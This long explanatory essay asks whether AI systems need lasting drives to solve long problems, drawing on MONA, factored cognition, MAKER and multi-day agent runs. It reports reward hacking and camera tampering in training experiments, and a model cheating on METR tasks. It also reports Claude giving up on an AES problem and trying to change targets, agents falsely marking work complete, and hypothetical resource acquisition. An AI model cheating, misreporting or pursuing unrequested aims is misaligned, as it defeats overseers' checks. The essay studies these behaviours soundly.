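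The third environment was a simple grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could collect extra reward by interfering with the camera. The researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account. When training considered only the next step and the evaluator had perfect foresight, the program behaved as intended. As the number of steps increased, the program interfered with the camera more often. When the researchers removed the evaluator's ratings, programs trained on single steps usually failed to complete the task, so even this small puzzle required foresight from some source.

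Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always produce strategies that take several steps. In another environment, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by cooperating across them. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more when they tried this, but went back to bidding against each other. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup and regard the experiment as inconclusive.

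These experiments show that rewarding the outcome of a sequence can teach a model to use one step to prepare for another. They don't show that the model wants the reward, since writing easy tests could be a habit that happened to be rewarded. One could check by telling the trained model, before it writes its tests, that independent tests will now decide its score. A model that wrote easy tests to score well would then have a reason to write better ones or to concentrate on the code.

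MONA has the reverse limitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its training objective gives a model no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but the proof doesn't cover the goals the model ends up with. In their blog post, they accept that these goals may differ from the model's reward. A model might reason about its goals and take a step that commits it to a longer plan. MONA would not have rewarded it for doing so, but other training or human text could have inclined it to.

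### Evaluators that know less

The evaluator in the grid was unusually well informed because the researchers first computed the best way to do the task as intended, then used that solution to rate every move. When they added larger random errors to the ratings, the program needed training that looked further ahead to perform well, but they still found a range in which it did the task without interfering with the camera.

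Nobody can compute the best next step in two weeks of original research. The programming and loan experiments were more realistic in this respect, because their evaluators judged only a narrow part of each first step. But each experiment had only two steps, and a good second step did not depend on anything the model had to discover in the first, so they do not answer Byrnes's objection about the airplane bolts.

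Letting the evaluator see what happens after a step can bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The model in training soon learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested evaluators that learned their ratings from examples. He first confirmed the original grid comparison using data the DeepMind team had released, without repeating the full training. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to unwanted behaviour 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect evaluator 0.0% of the time. With the best learned evaluator, the rate of unwanted behaviour was also zero, but the program did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time,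 compared with 99.9% for the perfect evaluator.

Heath points out that a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to misbehave, so this zero is weak evidence of safety. His runs were also short (at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original), and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have improved the program or brought back the unwanted behaviour.

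DeepSeek had the opposite problem with a learned evaluator while developing R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It trained a model to rate how helpful answers were, but under prolonged training the ratings kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such ratings only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. For reasoning problems, it did not use learned evaluators of either answers or reasoning steps, because models tend to exploit the evaluators' flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* thus gives a practical reason why developers prefer checking answers, at least where a program can check them.

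A commenter on the blog post asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked for agents that use computers. Shah replied that it often lowers the reward a model earns and that models did not yet do much serious reward hacking. He expected a computer-using agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. For example, if an overseer carelessly approved clicking the wrong link on a restaurant's website, they would probably approve going back at the next step. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each click. Mistakes on a website are usually visible at once, whereas a mathematician may take three days to discover that they chose the wrong lemma.

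### Signals inside the model

Training experiments compare what models do, but a habit and an aim can produce the same behaviour. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, could help tell them apart. If a model chooses its thoughts for their results, something inside it should correspond to the result it is working towards, how close it is to that result, or whether its current approach is worth continuing.

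Confidence is the clearest candidate so far. Oh and Gobet cite two 2023 studies in which confidence corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, so researchers can estimate it from a weighted sum of that activity. They also cite Ji-An and colleagues (2025) as suggesting that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a better guide to whether it is right than the confidence it states when asked.

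A confidence signal could help a solver decide when to stop, but only if the solver uses it. Oh and Gobet argue that current models mostly don't use such signals, because they stay with a poor first approach even though they contain signals that might have indicated the problem. They infer this from the models' failures, but a model might use the signal for some decisions and not others, or the signal might be wrong in exactly the cases where the model fails.

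Researchers can test whether a signal helps control a model's thinking by changing the signal while the model works. If they raise the confidence signal halfway through a proof and the model then stops and gives its answer, the signal helps control how long it thinks. If the model carries on as before, the signal may only be a by-product. They could also change a signal for the value of the current approach and see whether the model switches to another one. Adding "Wait" to the text is much cruder, because it forces the model to continue without showing what would normally have made it stop.

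Reading the model's chain of thought cannot replace these tests. Oh and Gobet describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's descriptions of some intermediate steps of its work were accurate, but its explanation of how it had done simple addition was made up.

Even if a signal for the goal clearly controlled the model's choices, it might vanish when the task ended. Researchers could test this by cancelling the task halfway through, giving the model an unrelated one and checking whether the old signal still influenced what it did.

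## Experiments that divide a long problem among short-lived workers

Suppose that, instead of one mathematician, several hundred people worked on her theorem for fifteen minutes each. None of them would need to care about the proof for longer than that, and some might not know what their piece was for. If such a group could solve hard problems, the argument for outcome-seeking drives would apply at most to the group as a whole.

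The research organisation Ought calls this way of working factored cognition. Its paper *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone with fifteen minutes to answer a question can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of herself, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the group has more than 10,000 members. Ought wanted to know what such a group could and could not do. Part of the appeal was that developers could train a model to imitate short pieces of work and then combine many copies of it, an idea central to Christiano's approach to AI safety.

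### Passing a puzzle along

In Ought's relay programming experiment, people took turns of about ten minutes on a puzzle and left notes for whoever came next. The puzzles resembled those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One Project Euler problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. The useful idea is that two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their digits match after sorting. Nobody has a piece of work to hand over until somebody has this idea, after which the next person can write the sorting code without knowing what the puzzle is.

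*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment whose organisers hoped to get a sense of how difficult it is to solve problems by relay. In the discussion, a participant recalled that one puzzle about prime numbers clearly needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. A relay among a few people could not settle whether factored cognition works, because the thought experiment involves thousands of workers who can each delegate.

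### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) ran a more controlled experiment, in which people judged arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, Ought counted the main claim as false.

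Of the 49 claims, 24 were true. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judging the two-layer arguments step by step gave the right verdict on 69% of the claims. Ten of the eleven claims that passed were true, but 14 true claims failed. Ought chose how to combine the estimates after seeing the results, and a different setting gave only 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

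Some errors arose because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. Judges also tended not to notice when an argument lacked evidence it needed. Ought concluded that the method could catch some bad arguments but was brittle, and expected larger arguments with simpler steps to work better.

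In every trial, someone who had read the whole review divided the argument into pieces beforehand, so the experiment tested whether short-lived workers can check the pieces but not whether they can identify them.

### A million moves without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A language model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand errors.

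*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made every move correctly. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the current position and the previous move, returned one move and the new position, and then ended. MAKER made several calls for each move and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes.

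Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right move wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

When one call in a thousand is wrong, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one move in a billion. The table shows the resulting chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error.

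| Lead required | One call in 1,000 wrong | One call in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | About 0% | About 0% |
| 2 | 35% | About 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. In practice, the model made errors much more often on a few positions than on others, and one move took 18 votes. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, so the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often.

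At three or more calls per move, the solution took over three million calls. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer puzzle needs only slightly more calls per move. Giving each worker more moves increases the number of calls far more. If one move in a hundred were wrong, a worker given 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and correct answers would hardly ever collect enough votes to win.

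The prompt gave the workers the method. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether the workers could carry out a strategy, not whether they had the insight to devise one. Their result is strong evidence that a system can be reliable over a million dependent steps even if no worker lasts longer than one step, but these workers did not have to make any of the mathematician's decisions.

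In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let model calls propose ways of splitting a multiplication into simpler parts and vote on them. The system got all of the five-digit multiplications right and 95% of the six-digit ones. Here the calls did find the split themselves, although people have long known how to split multiplication.

### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could do research and development in roughly this way. The work already consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting designs, testing them and assessing feedback, and a separate AI service could perform each one. His example of a safe service is a superb translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but would end each job with a translated text. Making it better and more efficient at translating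 would concentrate its computation on the translation and give it no use for plans beyond that. Some services would coordinate others, so the collection could be very capable without containing an agent with open-ended goals.

One objection is that someone still has to decide how to divide the problem, notice dead ends and combine the results. Those were the mathematician's hardest decisions, and calling coordination a service does not make it short or simple. Drexler himself expected that defining new search spaces for automated systems would depend on human insight for some time.

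*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve can be broken into nested parts, and that doing so can exponentially reduce how much text a model has to hold at once. But language models do not reliably find suitable parts without training. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that several models delegated only sporadically when given long documents, and sometimes passed on the original question unchanged. A model trained to delegate learned to fit the division to the task.

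### A coordinator that starts afresh

The objection is most serious if the coordinator has to keep running for the whole fortnight. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, tested a coordinator that doesn't run the whole time. The test problems had no known best answer, and included speeding up low-level programs and rewriting Git, a large piece of software, in another programming language.

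In each round, a model called the Advisor reads the best solution so far and a summary of what the group has tried. It assigns an experiment to each Worker, normally three in total, and then its session ends. Each Worker makes several attempts, each in a new session, and sees only its assignment, its own current version and feedback on its last attempt. A separate program scores every attempt, and only the scaffold keeps information between sessions.

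One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. After a billion tokens, the group averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, while the best of three rival systems averaged 1,276 with the same model and budget. The group also finished first on every other task, though on the four software projects it trailed the strongest rival after a quarter of the budget.

One rival system, CORAL, uses agents that keep long-running sessions. One CORAL run showed that continuous memory can preserve a decision to give up as well as an aim. The last improvement in that run came after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

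The Advisor used less than 1% of the tokens, but its choice of experiments mattered. When Zhang and colleagues stopped passing its assignments to the Workers, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and the starting point. Workers without assignments repeatedly built the same feature.

The designers also built some foresight into the scaffold. They anticipated that good ideas often start badly, so when the Advisor sends a Worker in a new direction, the scaffold lets that Worker keep improving its version even while it scores worse than the group's best. This gives the approach time to pay off without any Worker having to anticipate the slow start. The rule "finish any lemma you start" worked in much the same way when it got a solver through the uninformative first step of the two-step conjecture.

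This is good evidence that a coordinator can choose a division and revise it without remembering its earlier reasoning. It is weaker evidence that forgetting is an advantage, because the rival systems differed in other ways and most comparisons used a single run. It also doesn't show that the workers had no aims, since a session can include reading code, running tests and changing plans, and a Worker could have an aim within its thinking until the session ended. All the tasks came with a program that scored each attempt, whereas nobody can give the mathematician a score for a half-finished proof.

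### What a note leaves out

Partial understanding is harder to pass on than scores or code. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found this with 56 small text games whose rules were hidden. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents given the rules nearly always succeeded. Liu compared one agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed on a 300-character note. For four of the six models, the last agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four plays, and for the other two it did worse.

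Liu then changed one part of the handover at a time. A new agent given the full record of earlier games did about as well as the agent that had played them. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the games where their loss had been largest. Asking for a more careful or better organised note made little difference.

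Liu's explanation is that when a rule takes several games to work out, agents at first have only observations that none of them can interpret. An agent doesn't write these down because they don't seem important, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The mathematician's replacement would have the same trouble if the mathematician had left a puzzling example out of her notes because she couldn't say why it mattered.

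These results count against one reason for thinking that hard problems need a continuous thinker with a lasting drive. The single agent did better because it had more evidence, and its advantage disappeared when a newcomer could read that evidence. However, the games were small, and the complete record of eight games is much shorter than the record of two weeks' research.

Handing work over can also weaken conclusions already reached. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied findings that should have stopped an agent from acting. When one agent summarised its work for another, the summary could mention the subject of a finding and still fail to stop the next agent. In a relay of mathematicians, "this lemma is false" might become "this lemma is difficult", and the next person might spend three days trying to prove it.

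### Whether the group wants the result

A group can want a result in Soares's behavioural sense even if none of its workers has a lasting aim, just as a company can pursue a larger market share for decades while its entire staff changes.

MAKER fits Soares's sense of wanting only narrowly. It recovers from its workers' mistakes, but its rule works only from positions on one path. If someone moved a disk to a legal position off that path, the workers would never reach the goal, even if they followed the rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' group of agents comes much closer to wanting in this sense. When an experiment fails, the Advisor reads the result and tries something else, and any Worker can be replaced. The score that people chose, the scaffold's loop and the Advisor's judgement in each round together keep the group on course.

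Drexler maintains that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximising some quantity, even if each service is rational. But he accepts that organisations may be drawn towards goals such as acquiring resources, and dividing the work does not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues restricted the Workers' access to files and the network, and every run ended when its budget did, so the group could not treat the budget as an obstacle. If the Advisor could spend money and slow tests were holding up progress, it might assign a Worker to rent more computers. The Worker would only be completing its assignment, and the next Advisor would find the new computers listed among the group's resources.

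Such a group is easier for people to control because whatever lasts is in the scaffold, where they can read it, change it or restore an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues warn that the saved work can still pass on problems. If a Worker writes code that exploits a flaw in the scoring program, the scaffold may save that code as the best solution and give it to the other Workers to build on.

### What divides well

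A problem divides well when a worker can finish a piece, and others can check and use it, without knowing how the rest is going. The test for prime numbers was such a piece. So was the search for a counterexample to the mathematician's lemma, since any of a hundred strangers might find one and anyone could verify it.

Some problems also gain more from a fresh start than from continuity. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave agents a machine-learning task. Agents that worked alone for twelve hours averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 at the end. The better of two separate six-hour attempts averaged 57.6, and teams of two that shared their findings for six hours averaged 57.4. The gain over a single agent therefore came mostly from the second attempt, and sharing added nothing measurable in teams of two.

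*Eureka* (2026) notes that neighbouring parts of a long task often share the same information, tools and checks for a long time, and asks which of them should go to one agent with a persistent memory. The experiments of Ought and Liu suggest keeping parts together when their evidence means little until someone sees it all at once. The mathematician's decision to drop induction was partly like this, because it rested on a week of small disappointments as well as on the counterexample.

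A newcomer who reads the whole record can make up much of the difference, but the reading takes longer as the record grows. Suppose people in a relay work fifteen-minute turns, and each writes one page and reads a page a minute. By the sixteenth turn, less than four hours into the work, reading the record would take the entire turn. From then on, people would have to work from summaries or stay longer.

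## What AI systems that work for hours or days show

An AI system that works for days has to pass its work from one session to the next, much as people in a relay do, because no single session can hold everything it has done. Several of these systems produced original research in 2026, and some of the people who ran them described what they asked for and when they stepped in. Their accounts partly show who chose each problem, who proposed and dropped approaches, and who decided whether to continue.

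### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving who wrote a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

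People had set the problem. The US government publishes candidates such as HAWK so that outsiders can look for flaws, and experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. Several copies of the model worked on it as agents that could message one another. They worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking.

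The agents decided which ideas to pursue, and their most important decision was whether to pursue the idea behind the attack. Two agents investigated it. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. An agent working alone might never have returned to the idea after rejecting it. If five agents each have a 50% chance of wrongly dropping a good idea, and they judge independently, all five will drop it only about 3% of the time. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so the real benefit is smaller. Even so, a group of agents can look persistent when its individual members give up easily.

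Anthropic does not say who ended the run. The model wrote a program that carried out the attack from start to finish, so success was easy to recognise, and deciding to stop probably took little judgement.

### A problem the model kept abandoning

Anthropic's other main project gives more evidence about persistence, because the company published the researcher's messages. The researcher built a scaffold in which Claude could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked it to improve on the best known attack against a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude would not engage with the problem. It wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and that for a different outcome "the target has to change".

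The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try without a lot of prompting. After this one message, Claude rewrote the scaffold to call for genuinely new ideas, and made some progress on one weakened version of the cipher. The researcher then asked it to try a stronger one. Over the next three days Claude wrote several hundred million tokens and received three more substantive messages. A few hours in, it was still looking for simple attacks, and the researcher told it to aim higher. The next morning it wanted to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher refused. That night the researcher repeated that the aim was hard findings, not easy ones. Three days later Claude had the central idea of its attack, which it refined over a few more days. By then it had written about a billion tokens in all.

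None of these messages contained any mathematics. They resemble the reminders without hints that someone could give a patient with athymhormia, and Claude went on to solve a hard problem over several days. Besides encouraging Claude, the messages conveyed the value judgements that the problem deserved a large effort and that an easy result was not enough. A controller that applied the value of computation would stop if it estimated that success was almost impossible, and continue if a trusted person gave a higher estimate.

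Giving up early therefore does not show that Claude had no drive to find an attack, because a solver that badly wanted one but thought it out of reach would also stop. Claude's attempt to change ciphers is just as ambiguous. Claude may have had a habit of suggesting alternatives when stuck, or it may have wanted some kind of success and looked for an easier one.

Within a session, Claude controlled its thinking much as the mathematician does. In the session that produced the central idea, it read earlier agents' findings and criticisms of their work. It proposed and rejected several ideas, tested the one that looked right, and wrote a report for later agents. Checking the result took people far longer. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, because nobody could test this attack by running it, as they could with the one on HAWK.

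### Credit for ideas, and a run that failed

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices, which had been an open problem for decades. In a statement quoted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three researchers say the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the work, simplified it and made it clearer.

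That statement attributes the ideas to the model but does not describe how anyone controlled the search. Astra might have found the method in one long session, dropping bad approaches as it went. Or its users might have started many sessions and kept the one that worked, in which case much of the persistence would have been theirs. So although the paper is strong evidence of what a model can discover, the statement about its origins does little to establish whether the model kept itself going.

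The programmer Armin Ronacher asked the model Astra to explore a version of the programming language Python with two unusual features, and deliberately let it decide how to work. It could manage its own memory, keep notes in a folder and start other agents. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had written a lot of code but, by his account, delivered nothing of value.

| | HAWK | Weakened AES | New version of Python |
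|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the problem | People | People, who twice kept the model from changing it | Ronacher |
| Who proposed approaches | The agents | The agents | The agents |
| Who dropped approaches | The agents, once wrongly | The agents, which also tried to drop the problem | Left to the agents |
| Who kept the work going | Mostly the agents and their scaffold | The researcher's messages and the scaffold | The agents and their scaffold |
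| Who judged the result | The agents' own program, then people | People, over nearly a month | Ronacher |

Ronacher's agents had the most freedom to direct themselves and produced the least, though his goal was also much vaguer than attacking a particular cipher. For at least 35 hours, the system either failed to recognise that its work was worthless or recognised it and carried on. Either way, it persisted without enough of the monitoring that would have made its persistence useful.

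### How software keeps a coding project going

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long coding project to one whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. ("Harness" is Anthropic's word for a scaffold.) A scaffold for this kind of work runs roughly as follows:

1. The first session turns the user's request into a list of features to build. It also creates a script that sets up the software, a file for recording progress and a first saved version of the code.
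2. A new session starts with no memory of the previous one. It reads the files and takes one unfinished feature from the list.
3. It builds the feature and tests it by using the program as a customer would.
4. If the test passes, the session marks the feature as complete. It then saves the code, notes what it did and ends.
5. A script starts another session. A simple stopping rule is to continue until every feature on the list has passed its test or the budget runs out.

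The parts correspond to failures that Anthropic's engineers had observed. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists three of them. Agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. Later sessions saw that much of the work was done and wrongly declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

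Testing matters more as the list gets longer. Suppose a project has 40 features and each attempt at one has a 95% chance of working. If the agent marks every feature complete after one attempt, there is a 13% chance that all 40 work. If a test catches nine faults in ten, and the agent tries again whenever the test fails, the chance rises to 81%. A scaffold with a loop but no tests would be just as persistent but would usually deliver a faulty program.

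In a later version, Anthropic divided the work among a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator. The system built whole applications over several hours without help. Because the evaluator is separate, the generator no longer decides alone whether its code is good enough, much as the mathematician needs her co-author to accept her proof.

The software that keeps an agent working across sessions can be very simple. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, writes that someone can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one structured text file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes this setup recoverable, secure and easy to observe. Without a script that restarts the model until a list is empty, the project would stop when the first session ended. Yet the script contains no knowledge of how to build anything, and few people would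 say it wants the project finished.

Some of these arrangements become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic warns that every scaffold contains assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Its example is the fresh starts that kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, which it later tried with Claude Opus 4.5. Developers can find out which part of the system's persistence now comes from the model itself by keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model in this way.

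### The cut between model and software

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general account of where control lies in such systems. It divides an agent into a learned core, usually a language model, and a runtime, the software that carries out what the core writes. The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between them, named after Descartes's division between mind and body, though the paper uses the term only as a label for a design.

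In a strongly divided system, the runtime determines what the model may do, what counts as success, what to do after an error, what to remember and when to stop. The model has access to these rules only if the software includes them in its input. The paper calls control by the runtime exogenous and control learned by the model endogenous. Choosing which lemma to try next is usually endogenous, while deciding whether there will be another session tomorrow is usually exogenous.

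Brains have no such boundary. Nervous systems evolved to control bodies, and prediction developed because it improved that control. A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then add ways for it to act. According to the paper, this works because human text is already a product of control. The text shows how people split up tasks, follow procedures and correct their errors, so a model that has learned from it can suggest a sensible next step without finding it by trial and error. A model could pick up the habits of persistent people without their drives, though learning to predict people who want things might also involve learning something like wanting.

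Dividing the work between the model and the software has drawbacks. The two exchange information only as text, so the model's impression that an approach is going badly affects the software only if the model writes it down and the software is built to respond to it. Results can also depend heavily on details such as how the software formats prompts, stores notes or handles a failed step. The same model may look reliable in one scaffold and erratic in another, and a small fix to the software can reveal abilities that nobody knew the model had.

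In the AES project, the same model gave up under the original setup and succeeded after it had rewritten the scaffold. The researcher also changed the version of the cipher and kept sending messages, so this was not a controlled comparison. Better-controlled comparisons by Dahal et al. and Zhang et al., which kept the model and budget fixed, also found that the scaffold made a difference. None of these comparisons shows what the model would have done if it had been free to stop at any time and nobody had asked it to continue.

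*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes two options for where to put control of an AI system. Developers can keep control outside the model and offer it as a service that advises people, as Drexler proposed. People can then reject the advice, but they may come to rely on it so much that they no longer control anything. Developers can also put control inside the model by building integrated agents that learn when to search for information, backtrack and stop. Such agents might cope better with surprises but would be harder to inspect and restrain.

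The paper predicts that control will gradually move from the surrounding software, or scaffold, into the model unless developers deliberately prevent it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools teaches a model its own conventions for stopping and recovering from errors, even if the scaffold stays the same. Companies may also sell the model and scaffold as one product, which hides the boundary from users. The prediction is based on an argument about training, not on measurements of where control lies in successive models. In the AES project, a very capable model still needed a person to insist on the goal, which suggests that the shift was incomplete in mid-2026.

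### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR has people do the tasks, runs the model on each one six times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need.

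Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model works alone for eight hours. The model may also succeed much more or less than half the time on a particular task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

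METR also tries to use tasks that cannot be split into independent parts. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is close to the thinking the mathematician does over two weeks. But each run uses a scaffold and has a limit on time and tokens, so the score measures the model and its software together, and the testers decide how long the model may keep working.

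The measure has become less precise as models have improved. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

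METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly but remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The successes with HAWK and spanning trees fit this pattern, since other people or programs could check the results. Someone choosing a new research direction may wait months to learn whether the choice was good, so there is much less to reward in training.

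Performance in ordinary work also seems to lag behind the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Models can fail such tasks because they lack context or skill, so these results do not show that they lack persistence.

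### Acting outside the task

Persistence becomes dangerous if a model gets around obstacles in ways nobody allowed. METR saw a mild form of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Metavert reports that the model cheated on some tasks, so METR could not reliably estimate its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The size of the gap suggests that the model cheated often on the longest tasks. Those are also the hardest, so it may have cheated because it could not solve them honestly rather than because they were long.

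*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that stronger training on results could make cheating more common, because agents may learn to exploit gaps in the reward or in the software's checks. The software can still limit what an agent can do, but the model increasingly determines how the agent interprets those limits and whether it finds a way around them.

The cheating in METR's tests does not show whether persistence causes a model to break the rules. To find out, testers would have to give one model many versions of the same blocked task, changing only how strongly the instructions or scaffold urge it to finish. If it broke the rules more often under stronger urging, the pressure to finish would be part of the cause. The messages in the AES project applied this kind of pressure, and Anthropic reports that Claude turned to an easier target there, not that it sought more resources.

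### Telling a drive from a reminder

People mostly publish the long runs that succeed. A company that tried twenty problems and wrote up the two it solved would make its models seem much more persistent than they are. Anthropic was unusually open about Claude's early refusals, but it described them in a report on the eventual success. Ronacher's account is useful partly because he had no breakthrough to announce.

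Even with complete records, the source of the model's persistence would be uncertain, because we would expect steady progress over several days both from a model with a drive and from one whose software restates the goal at the start of every session.

When a fresh session begins, the model has only its trained weights and the text the scaffold gives it. Developers finished training it before anyone assigned the project, so the specific aim of attacking a weakened AES had to come from the text. The model could bring a general inclination, such as a tendency to finish whatever it finds unfinished, and that inclination would be present in every session of every project.

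Researchers could look for such an inclination by giving a model, in a new session, a folder of half-finished work and a small unrelated request, without telling it to continue the old project. If the model did the small task and left the folder alone, its earlier persistence probably depended on the scaffold's reminders. If it kept returning to the old work, even when that delayed the new request, some of the drive would be coming from the model.

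Models write many of the notes themselves. After one message from a researcher, Claude rewrote the scaffold that would direct its own later sessions, passing on what the researcher wanted. But suppose a session wrote into the files an aim that nobody had asked for, such as keeping spare computing power for future projects. Later sessions might pursue it as faithfully as the rest of their instructions, and the aim would last even though no session remembered adopting it.
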